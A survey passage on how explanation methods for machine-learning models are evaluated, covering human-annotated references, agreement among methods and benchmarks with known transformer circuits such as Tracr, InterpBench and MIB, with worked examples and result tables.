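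| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.244 | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.186 | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Attention was closest to the human marks on five datasets, while LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six. DeYoung and colleagues conclude that attention may give plausible but unfaithful explanations.

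The two largest leads for attention look like an artefact. If a method gives every word the same score, its precision–recall curve has only two points. Precision is $p$, the share of marked words, at full recall, and 1 by convention at zero recall. The area under a straight line between these points is $(1+p)/2$. If we use the random scores to estimate $p$, this area is 0.507 for Evidence Inference and 0.537 for BoolQ, close to the reported 0.506 and 0.525. These datasets have by far the longest documents, so the attention weights may have been practically equal. On the other five datasets, attention leads on three and LIME on two, which is much weaker evidence that attention is the more plausible method.

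The two kinds of score still differ clearly on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset. Attention matched the human marks better than LIME did, but removing LIME's top words changed the prediction nearly six times as much as removing attention's. LIME has some advantage in the removal test because it also works by removing words.

### Chest X-rays

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared both explanation methods and radiologists with a human reference. Two radiologists created the reference by outlining ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, on a test set of 668 X-rays. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, so that Saporta and colleagues could score the radiologists in the same way as the explanation methods.

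The study tested seven methods on networks that had learned only which findings each X-ray contained, not their locations. The main comparison used only the cases in which the network had correctly detected the finding. Grad-CAM did best overall, but its IoU was significantly lower than the radiologists' for five findings and higher for two. On average, its IoU was about a quarter lower than theirs. Its hit rate was lower for seven findings and significantly higher for none.

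Grad-CAM had some of its worst results on support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes. The network detected these very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM had an IoU of 0.163 and a hit rate of 0.357. Part of the reason is that Grad-CAM produced a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, which Saporta and colleagues stretched to the size of the X-ray, usually about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. Each cell was therefore over 140 pixels wide, too wide to trace a thin tube. Scores were also lower for findings that were small, elongated or irregular.

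Saporta and colleagues recommend reporting both scores. In one X-ray with fluid around the lungs, the IoU was only 0.078, but the heatmap's highest point was a hit. In another X-ray, two outlines of the same finding had an IoU of 0.682, but the chosen point was a miss.

The radiologists' results also show that these scores don measure how faithful an explanation is to the network. The three radiologists never saw the network, so their outlines contain no information about how it works and would be the least faithful explanations in the comparison. They still scored better overall than all seven methods.

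### A mask with several levels

A segmentation mask gives every part of an object the same weight. Mohseni and colleagues instead asked ten people per image to select the areas that best represented the object, and weighted each pixel by how many of them selected it. They did this for 1,100 photographs and used a similar procedure for 400 texts.

Weighting each part of an object by how many annotators select it, instead of using a single mask, can reverse the ranking of two explanations. Suppose that a cat's face, body and tail take up equal areas, and that ten annotators select the face, three select the body and one selects the tail, which gives weights of 1, 0.3 and 0.1. Against these weights, an explanation that highlights only the face has a mean absolute error of 0.13, and one that highlights the whole cat has an error of 0.53. Against a single mask of the whole cat, the face-only explanation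 has an error of 0.67 and the whole-cat explanation has an error of 0.

Mohseni and colleagues scored Grad-CAM explanations of 100 photographs of cats and dogs against both references. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.896. They also had 200 people rate the explanations from 1 to 10. These ratings correlated more strongly with scores from the weighted masks (0.428) than with scores from the single masks (0.268), but the weighted-mask scores still account for only about 18% of the variation in the ratings.

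Some of the rest comes from the raters' habits. They penalized heatmaps that missed part of the animal more than those that extended into the background, and they judged LIME's blocky maps differently from Grad-CAM's smooth ones. No rater gave any explanation fewer than three points, although some explanations scored very low against both references.

Mohseni and colleagues corrected for annotators' unsteady hands by removing everything outside the object's exact outline from the weighted masks. As a result, the reference would exclude the rails even if an annotator thought that they helped to identify a train.

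### How far annotators agree

ERASER reports agreement as Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of words on which two annotators make the same choice and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa was lowest for BoolQ and CoS-E, at 0.62, and highest for FEVER, at 0.85, although the FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents. For Evidence Inference there is no figure, because DeYoung and colleagues did not have doctors mark the same articles twice.

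Some of these figures probably overstate agreement. For the film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared each of two annotators with the majority vote of both. If a word needs both votes to count, each annotator has necessarily marked almost every word that counts, which would explain the recall of 0.989. The precision of 0.693 is more informative, because it suggests that the second annotator did not mark about three in ten of the words the first one marked. The reported F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.799, but comparing the two annotators directly would give about 0.69.

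Radiologists also disagree with each other. The three competitors' average IoU with the reference was 0.720 for enlarged hearts and lower for the other nine findings. Saporta and colleagues point out that the borders of a finding are partly up to clinical discretion, and that radiologists learn different conventions in different places. The competitors agreed with the reference much more on where a finding was than on its exact borders, with hit rates above 0.9 for four findings.

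Agreement between annotators therefore limits how much a small distance can mean. Once a method is as close to one annotator's marks as a second annotator is, further improvement may only reflect the first annotator's habits. A method can still exceed this level. Grad-CAM's IoU for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) was 56% higher than the radiologists'. Averaging more annotators' marks makes the reference more stable but hides real disagreement about what counts as evidence.

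### Right for reasons no person would give

Even if all annotators agreed, their marks might have little to do with the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. If people understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation, they wouldn't need one, and for the same reason they can't supply a correct reference explanation. Annotators also mark evidence for the right answer, but an explanation method has to explain the model's wrong answers too.

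The claim about people's knowledge is too strong as a general rule, because an experimenter who trains a network on random labels and a planted watermark knows what the network must be using. But the claim is convincing for ordinary photographs and texts, where nobody has this knowledge. For example, no annotator would highlight "Posting" as evidence of atheism, so LIME would score worse for reporting that the newsgroup classifier relied on it.

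One model in ERASER has two parts. The first selects words from a film review, and the second predicts the verdict from those words alone. When trained without human annotations, the model predicted verdicts with an F1 score of 0.920, but its selected words matched the human annotations with an F1 score of only 0.322. DeYoung and colleagues regard such selections as faithful by construction, since the second part receives no other input. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting such claims untested. The first part processes the whole review, so its choice of words could encode its own prediction. Whether or not the selections are faithful, the model predicts well from words that people mostly did not choose.

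An unfaithful explanation can also score well. A program that outlines the main object in a photograph would score almost perfectly against segmentation masks without using the network. A text generator trained on human explanations can produce convincing reasons that have no connection to the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in this case, because the judge will believe that it shows how the model reached its prediction.

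### What human references can still test

One defence, as with planted features, is to score only correct and confident predictions. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's overlap with the reference rose with the network's confidence (Spearman correlation 0.285 across all findings). Their method may have produced part of this correlation, because in the full-dataset analysis they blanked the heatmap whenever the predicted probability fell below a cut-off, which sets the overlap to zero for the least confident predictions. Scoring only correct and confident predictions discards the wrong ones, which users often most want explained, and keeps correct ones made for a bad reason.

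Another defence is that human references measure how useful an explanation is. Mohseni and colleagues do not claim to measure fidelity to the model, and assume that the explanations they score are already faithful. But resemblance to human annotations is only a rough proxy for usefulness. A heatmap that repeats what a radiologist has already seen may help her less than one that shows that the network relies on the wrong part of the image.

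Testing how well people do their task with explanations measures usefulness more directly. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 scans, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. Because the heatmaps always came second, some of the gain may come from having seen the scans before. The heatmaps also matched radiologists' outlines well, with an IoU of 0.72, but the study can't show that this match caused the gain.

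A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

The remaining defence is to use the distance to judge the model instead of the explanation method. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, average the agreement between a model's explanations and human ones over many inputs to compare models. A large distance could then be a sign that a hospital's network relies on something other than the disease. But as Saporta and colleagues point out, the explanation method may be at fault instead, or both may be.

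Evaluators can tell these cases apart only if they have other evidence that the method is faithful to this kind of network, such as tests with planted features. Even then, a large distance from the annotations doesn't prove that the network is faulty. Radiologists detect a collapsed lung partly by the absence of normal lung tissue near the edge of the chest, and a network may use the absence of other patterns that no annotator thought to mark.

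## Agreement among methods as the reference

An evaluator who has neither annotators nor a planted feature can run several explanation methods on the same prediction, combine their outputs and use the result as the reference. DFKI lists seven works that compare several methods on the assumption that high agreement indicates a reliable explanation. In practice, though, the methods often disagree.

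### How often methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees typically looked at the top five to ten features of each explanation.

Krishna and colleagues then applied the agreement scores they had drawn from these interviews to a set of news sentences, a set of photographs and two tables. The tables were COMPAS, with seven features for each of 4,937 defendants, and German Credit, with 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. On each table they trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, but used only LIME and KernelSHAP on the tree models, which have no gradients.

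For the neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on at least some defendants. Sampling error can't explain much of this disagreement. Seven features have only 128 subsets, so KernelSHAP evaluated them all and returned exact Shapley values. The other sampling methods had ample samples.

Much of the disagreement probably comes instead from methods measuring different things. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but neither method in the first pair agreed with either method in the second. The first pair measures slopes, while the second measures contributions.

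The methods agreed less on German Credit than on COMPAS, but random explanations also agree less there, with a rank agreement of 0.05 compared with 0.14 on COMPAS. For the news sentences, which averaged about 44 words, Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words. Most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1, and chance would give about 0.02.

On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole segments, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a regression to samples with hidden segments, so they agree partly because they are two versions of the same procedure.

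### How people choose between them

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies, pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network. The participants saw some disagreement in 96% of the pairs. This figure doesn't show how common disagreement is, because the researchers chose the pairs to cover various levels of agreement.

When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option and gradient × input in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, another third cited a better fit with intuition, and 23% said that LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for tabular data. Fit with intuition is a test of plausibility, and none of these reasons depends on what the network computed.

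Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method or the one with the best documentation, and five described no way to resolve them. Only two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper's summary reports that 86% of responses described arbitrary rules or no solution, which is 12 of these 14 people.

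### Averages, centres and weighted votes

If nobody can tell which method to trust, one option is to use them all. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, scale each heatmap so that its values sum to 1 and take the average, which they call AGG-Mean. They support it with an identity. If $e_1, \dots, e_J$ are the explanations from $J$ methods, $\bar e$ is their mean and $t$ is the true explanation, then

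$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \lVert e_j - t\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar e - t\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \lVert e_j - \bar e\rVert^2.$$

The left side is the average error of the methods. The last term measures how much they disagree and can't be negative, so the error of the mean is never larger than the average error.

This result is weaker than it looks. It compares the mean with the average method, and the best method may be much closer to the truth. It also holds for any $t$, so if we replace the true explanation with a wrong one, the mean is still closer to the wrong one than the methods are on average.

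Rieger and Hansen's second way of combining explanation methods, AGG-Var, divides the methods' average for each pixel by their disagreement about that pixel plus a constant. Rieger and Hansen also ran a deletion test on five image networks, removing one segment at a time and scoring the results so that higher is better.

| Network | Best single method | Its score | AGG-Mean | AGG-Var |
|---|---|---|---|---|
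| Inception | Grad-CAM | 78.7 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| ResNet101 | Grad-CAM | 77.8 | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| ResNet50 | Guided backpropagation | 80.9 | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 86.1 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Xception | SmoothGrad | 75.0 | 76.7 | 76.7 |

The mean matched or beat every individual method on all five networks, and the best individual method varied from one network to another. A user who doesn't know which method suits her network therefore has a practical reason to average. AGG-Var adds little because its constant is ten times the average disagreement, so doubling a pixel's disagreement from the average lowers its score by only about 8%.

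Averaged explanations are also harder to manipulate. An attacker can alter an image slightly so that the model's output stays the same but the explanation resembles that of another image. When Rieger and Hansen attacked single methods this way, the explanation's correlation with the attacker's target rose by 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.54 when they attacked an average of three methods.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, treat the mean as one case of a more general idea, the explanation with the smallest total distance to the others:

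$$e^* = \arg\min_e \sum_j D(e, e_j)^p$$

This central explanation may differ from every explanation the methods returned. If $D$ is the Euclidean distance and $p = 2$, it is the mean. If $D$ is the absolute difference and $p = 1$, it is the median, taken feature by feature. For rankings, if $D$ counts the pairs of features in reversed order, finding the centre amounts to applying the Kemeny–Young rule, a voting system. The choice of distance therefore determines both the reference and each method's score against it.

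Bhatt and colleagues prove a version of the same bound for unsquared distances and conclude that aggregating does better than using one method alone. As before, the proof compares the aggregate only with the average method. Their experiments mostly test other qualities. In one, they explained each input by averaging the Shapley values of its nearest neighbours, weighting closer neighbours more heavily. On the Adult income data, this reduced the average difference between the explanations of nearby inputs from 0.16 to 0.07. Averaging over neighbours smooths the explanations by design, so the reduction doesn't show that they are more faithful.

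An evaluator may also want to give some methods more weight than others. In *AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023), the weight depends on whether methods group the same inputs together. Suppose LIME explains the refused loan applicant in much the same way as five other applicants. If integrated gradients also gives those five applicants explanations close to hers, the two methods are well aligned. The procedure has four steps.

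1. Convert each method's attributions to ranks.
2. For methods $A$ and $B$ and an input $q$, find the inputs $c_1, \dots, c_k$ whose explanations under $A$ are nearest to that of $q$.
3. Compute the alignment

$$\frac{\sum_i \bigl(1 - D_A(q, c_i)\bigr)\, s_B(c_i)}{\sum_i \bigl(1 - D_A(q, c_i)\bigr)}, \qquad s_B(c_i) = 1 - \frac{D_B(q, c_i) - D_B^{\min}}{D_B^{\max} - D_B^{\min}},$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are distances between explanations under each method.

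4. Give each method a weight equal to its average alignment with the others, in both directions, and take the weighted average of the ranks.

The formula has a serious flaw because it can count opposite explanations as agreement. If method $B$ reverses every ranking that $A$ produces, the distances between inputs stay the same, so the formula gives $B$ the same alignment score as an exact copy of $A$. The two methods then increase each other's weights.

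Pirie and colleagues tested the combined rankings on eight datasets by using them to weight the features of a nearest-neighbour classifier or regression. AGREE matched or beat a plain average of ranks on seven datasets for explanations of single inputs, but brought no clear gain for explanations of a whole model. Weights based on Krishna and colleagues' agreement scores did about as well as weights based on neighbourhoods. The test is indirect, because a nearest-neighbour model improves when the weights favour features that predict the outcome, whether or not the original network used those features.

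### Why a majority might be right

The case for consensus resembles an old argument about juries. If each of three jurors is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. With five jurors, this rises to 84%. If they all copy one another, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many there are. If their mistakes are independent but each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right just 35% of the time.

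For attributions, suppose that every method's error consists of a shared part $b$ and an individual part that averages zero, with variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$ between any two methods. The expected squared error of the mean for one feature is then

$$b^2 + \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{J}\Bigr)\rho\right).$$

With five methods and no correlation, the individual part falls to a fifth of its original size. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to three fifths, and adding more methods can't bring it below a half. The shared part doesn't fall at all. Explanation methods can easily have a shared part, because many use the same baseline input or the same kind of sampling.

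### Four methods, one of them right

Suppose an evaluator wants to know what each feature contributes to the product $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), compared with having neither feature. The correct answer is (0.5, 0.5). Three methods use an unsuitable baseline input, (0, 1), in which the second feature is already present. Two of them return (1, 0), and the third returns (0.9, 0.1) because of sampling error. A fourth method uses the baseline (0, 0) and returns (0.5, 0.5).

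The mean of the four explanations is (0.85, 0.15). The method that returned (0.9, 0.1) is closest to it, at a distance of 0.07, followed by the two that returned (1, 0), at 0.21. The correct method is farthest away, at 0.49.

We can check Rieger and Hansen's identity on these numbers. The average squared error of the four methods is 0.33 and that of the mean is 0.245, so the mean beats the average method. But in unsquared distances, which Bhatt and colleagues use, the mean's error and the methods' average error are both 0.49, so averaging gains nothing, because all the errors are in the same direction.

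Other ways of combining the explanations make the problem worse. The median of each feature gives (0.95, 0.05), which is 0.64 from the correct answer, because a median limits the influence of outliers and the outlier here is correct. Weighting each method by 1 minus its average distance from the others gives a mean of (0.90, 0.10), which is 0.57 from the correct answer.

The choice of methods also moves the reference.

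| Methods included | Mean | Distance of (1, 0) | Distance of (0.9, 0.1) | Distance of (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | (0.85, 0.15) | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Without one (1, 0) | (0.80, 0.20) | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Without either (1, 0) | (0.70, 0.30) | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| All four and two more (0.5, 0.5) | (0.73, 0.27) | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| All four and four more (0.5, 0.5) | (0.68, 0.33) | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

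The correct method ranks first only when the comparison includes four copies of it. Nobody chose the published explanation methods as a balanced sample, so the consensus depends partly on how many variants of each idea researchers have developed.

Averaging can go wrong even if every method is right. The refused loan applicant's contributions were (4, 1, −2) compared with zero and (−1, −2, 0.4) compared with the average applicant. If three methods return the first explanation and one returns the second, their mean without rescaling is (2.75, 0.25, −1.4). This is the exact explanation for a comparison nobody asked for, with someone whose income, years in the job and debts are each a quarter of the average.

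### The same effect with trained networks

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, measured agreement among explanations of two language networks. One was a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, and the other was DistilBERT, a small transformer. They explained 500 inputs from each of five datasets and computed Kendall's correlation between the methods' rankings of all the words. The average correlation, taken only over methods that aren't closely related, was 0.43 for the recurrent network and 0.11 for DistilBERT.

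Related methods agreed much more. Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, and on DistilBERT their correlation ranged from 0.45 to 0.60. The table gives each method's average correlation with the others on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, calculated from the correlations that Neely and colleagues report. It shows how including a related method in the comparison can raise a method's average.

| Method | Three methods compared | Deep-SHAP added |
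|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Deep-SHAP | – | 0.18 |

DeepLIFT moves from last place to first, although neither its explanations nor the network has changed.

### Does agreement measure quality?

Neely and colleagues trace the use of agreement as a test to Jain and Wallace, who argued in 2019 that faithful methods must agree with one another. Jain and Wallace found only a weak correlation between attention weights and simple explanation methods, and took this as evidence against using attention as an explanation. Later papers presented higher agreement with established methods as evidence that their own versions of attention were more faithful.

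Neely and colleagues reject this test because it assumes that there is one ideal ranking and that a method is worse the further its ranking is from that ideal. By that standard, the low correlations they found would mean that at most one method is close to the ideal. They think it more likely that the assumption is wrong, since a ranking captures only a small part of what a network does and several rankings may be equally faithful.

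*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) supports this view by showing that some predictions have at least two correct explanations. When two features are present and either would be enough for the prediction, Shapley values split the credit between them while a sufficient set includes only one, and both explanations are correct.

Some of the low agreement may come from Kendall's correlation, which gives no extra weight to the top of a ranking. Two methods could agree on the few words that decide a film review's classification and still get a low correlation because they order the rest differently.

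Disagreement is still informative when two methods estimate the same quantity. If their explanations are a distance $d$ apart, at least one of them must be $d/2$ or more from the truth. In the four-method example, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) are 0.71 apart, so one of them has an error of at least 0.35. Agreement does not put an upper limit on the error. The two methods that return (1, 0) agree perfectly, and both have an error of 0.71.

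Neely and colleagues also see a use for agreement outside evaluation. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both called SHAP, but their average correlation was only 0.28, so users can't treat them as interchangeable.

### Agreement as a condition of trust

If agreement can't prove that an explanation is right, it might still be a minimum requirement. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, argue for this from the practice of science, where researchers trust a result more if several methods with different sources of error reach it. They propose that different explanation methods with the same goal should give similar explanations of the same prediction:

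$$d\bigl(X(z), \phi(\hat X(z))\bigr) < \varepsilon$$

Here $X(z)$ and $\hat X(z)$ are two methods' explanations of the prediction $z$, $\phi$ converts one into the form of the other, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that depends on the context.

Schuster and Boge add two safeguards. First, the methods should usually give different explanations for clearly different predictions or models. This guards against methods that agree whatever the network does, as edge detectors would on every photograph. Second, each method must be consistent on its own before it is included in the comparison, giving similar explanations for similar cases and different ones for different cases.

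These safeguards wouldn't catch the three methods in the product example, which respond to changes in the input and the model and are wrong only because they share an unsuitable baseline input. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness. Their study is purely conceptual and doesn't measure how often explanations that meet the conditions are right. They leave that to future work using benchmarks with known answers.

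Explanation methods need to agree only if they estimate the same quantity with the same baseline input. Schuster and Boge require agreement between methods that have the same goal, and they treat the disagreement between SHAP and LIME as a failure of this condition. They distinguish between the goals of explaining a whole model and explaining an individual decision. But the plain gradient and SHAP both explain the individual loan decision, and they disagree although both are exactly right.

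Agreement can also be a training target. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making the amount of disagreement a setting that developers control during training. A network trained this way may be easier to explain. But if developers trained it to make particular methods agree, their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is faithful.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) use agreement more modestly in *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth*. They call it commonness and report it separately from three other scores, which measure a method's bias relative to sampled Shapley values, how much of the network's internal features the explanation accounts for, and how stable the explanation is when part of the image is hidden. They note that methods with similar outputs are usually believed more reliable, but that common explanations don't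 always reflect what the network does. With separate scores, a reader can see when a method agrees with others but is still biased.

### Consensus across models

An evaluator can also keep the explanation method fixed and vary the model. In *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021) did this with more than 80 image networks. They used LIME to explain each network's output for the same picture, scaled the explanations and averaged them, then measured how close each network's explanation was to the average. They repeated the procedure with SmoothGrad.

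On photographs of birds, the average matched the outline of the bird better than any single network's explanation. Networks whose explanations were closer to the average also tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.81 for LIME and 0.78 for SmoothGrad on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. To see whether the choice of networks mattered, Li and colleagues scored 16 related networks against 20 different committees. The new scores had an average correlation of 0.96 with the original ones. This figure somewhat overstates how stable the scores are, because each committee contained all 16 of those networks and only 10 to 20 others.

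This consensus describes what image networks have in common, so it is a poor reference for explanations of any one of them. If a network recognises a bird by the branch it sits on, a faithful explanation highlights the branch and lies far from the consensus. As with human annotations, a large distance may then point to an unusual network instead of a bad explanation method.

*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) looks for consensus within the Rashomon set, all the models that perform about equally well on the same data. It keeps only the statements on which the models agree, instead of averaging their attributions. Suppose one model gives income, years in the job and debts the importances 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an equally good model gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Both rank debts last, so the consensus keeps that statement. They disagree about whether income or years in the job matters more, so the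 consensus leaves those two unordered. Averaging would have given both 0.45 and hidden the disagreement.

Leaving out disputed statements makes the result more cautious, which suits a researcher who wants to know what the data support regardless of which good model she trains. But the bank used one particular model to refuse its applicant. If income mattered most in that model, it mattered most in her refusal, and the consensus leaves this out because income did not matter most in another model that the bank never used.

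## Language models with known internals as the reference

Most of the references so far concern the features of an input. Researchers who study language models also want to know which parts of the network produced an output. Most language models are transformers. Their layers contain attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLPs, which are small networks that process each position separately. If a researcher builds or trains a model so that she knows which of these parts produce its output, she can use that knowledge as the reference explanation.

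### Circuits and edges

A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given task. We can draw the network as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are paths from one component's output to another's input. A circuit is then a set of edges.

Suppose a tiny transformer outputs whether the preceding letter in a sequence is an x. It has one MLP, which marks every x, followed by one attention head, which copies the mark from the previous position. Six edges connect the input, the MLP, the head and the output, and three of them form the circuit: input → MLP, MLP → head and head → output.

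A circuit-finding method gives each edge a score. Activation patching, the most direct method, runs the model on one sequence but replaces a single edge's value with the value it would have had on another sequence. The change in the output is that edge's score. Suppose a method returns the scores below, and we keep edges one at a time from the top.

| Edge | Score | In the circuit? | Share of circuit edges kept | Share of other edges kept |
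|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP → head | 0.9 | Yes | 1/3 | 0 |
| Head → output | 0.8 | Yes | 2/3 | 0 |
| Input → output | 0.5 | No | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Input → MLP | 0.4 | Yes | 1 | 1/3 |
| MLP → output | 0.2 | No | 1 | 2/3 |
| Input → head | 0.1 | No | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns trace the ROC curve. Its AUC is 8/9, or 0.89, because the circuit edge scores higher in eight of the nine pairs of a circuit edge and a non-circuit edge. If we compute the curve only from circuits of zero, three and six edges and join the points with straight lines, the area falls to 0.67, although the scores haven't changed.

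### Programs compiled into a transformer

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns readable code into transformer weights. The code is written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLPs can do. As with the hand-built networks for testing feature attribution, the researcher knows how the model works because she specified it.

Even when a model's internals are known, the correct circuit can depend on how the researcher removes an edge. In the tiny transformer, the edge from the input to the head carries the position of each letter, which the head needs to look one place back. Patching in the value from another sequence changes nothing, because the positions are the same, so the edge stays out of the circuit. Replacing the value with zeros destroys the position, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Against this four-edge reference, the same scores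 have an AUC of only 0.63.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found this problem in two compiled models. Three circuit-finding methods recovered the circuits perfectly once they removed edges the same way as the reference. The removal method therefore affects a circuit much as the baseline input affects a feature attribution.

Compiled models also differ from trained ones in that most of their weights and activations are zero. A method could do well on a compiled model by exploiting the zeros and then fail on a trained one. *Tracr* acknowledges that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

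### Training a network to follow a given circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) used compiled models as plans and trained new transformers to follow them. They ran the plan on one input but replaced one node's value with its value on a second input. They made the same swap at the matching node of the new transformer and trained the transformer to match the plan's output.

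This procedure alone doesn't control the nodes outside the circuit. Suppose the plan computes $3x + 2$ in one node. The new network could do the same while two spare nodes add $5x$ and $-5x$ to the output. These terms cancel, so the network passes every test on the matching node, but changing only one of the spare nodes would change the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore swapped values in the spare nodes too, and penalised any effect on the output.

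Gupta and colleagues made 86 models in this way, 85 from compiled programs and one from a simplified version of a circuit found in GPT-2. The models' weights resemble those of ordinarily trained transformers much more closely than compiled weights do. However, setting spare nodes to zero, instead of swapping in values from other inputs, affected the output. They acknowledge that the circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, although many researchers consider setting nodes to zero unreliable.

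They compared five methods on 16 of the models. ACDC tests edges one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output. Subnetwork probing, in one version for nodes and one for edges, learns which parts it can switch off while preserving the model's behaviour. Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates activation patching for all edges at once:

$$s_e = (m'_e - m_e)^\top \nabla_u L$$

Here $m_e$ and $m'_e$ are the edge's values on the original and the alternative input, $u$ is the input to the receiving component, and $L$ is the measure of the output. The fifth method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs, as integrated gradients does.

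ACDC had a significantly higher AUC than EAP and both versions of subnetwork probing, but did not differ significantly from EAP-IG. The evidence for a difference from node-based probing was strong (p ≈ 0.0004), and a randomly chosen ACDC score was higher in that comparison about 74% of the time.

Some of ACDC's lead may come from the way Gupta and colleagues trained the models. They found that the models had very small gradients, which could explain why EAP and subnetwork probing did badly. They call the benchmark a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on these small models won't give faithful results on large ones. That doesn't follow if the method fails because of small gradients that ordinary models don't have.

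### Known circuits beside real models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes one model with a known circuit and four ordinary language models, so researchers can check whether explanation methods rank the same way on both kinds. The ordinary models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The shared task is indirect object identification, in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Ben sat down, Ben passed the salt to" with "Anna".

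The real models have no known circuit, so Mueller and colleagues measured how well each method's circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. For a circuit $C$ in a network $N$, they define

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $m$ is the difference between the model's scores for two competing answers, and $\emptyset$ is the network with everything patched. If the difference is 4 for the full model, 0 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit under test, $f$ is 0.75. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between $f$ and 1 over ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and 0 is best.

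The table includes several variants of EAP, which replace an edge's value with an average, a learned constant or the value from an alternative input. Node attribution patching scores whole components. Information flow routes compares one component's output with the next one's input, without patching. Uniform gradient sampling learns which edges to keep.

| Method | Known circuit: AUC | GPT-2: CMD | Qwen: CMD | Gemma: CMD | Llama: CMD |
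|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Activation patching, edges | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP, average | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| EAP, alternative input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP, learned constant | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | – | – |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
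| Node attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
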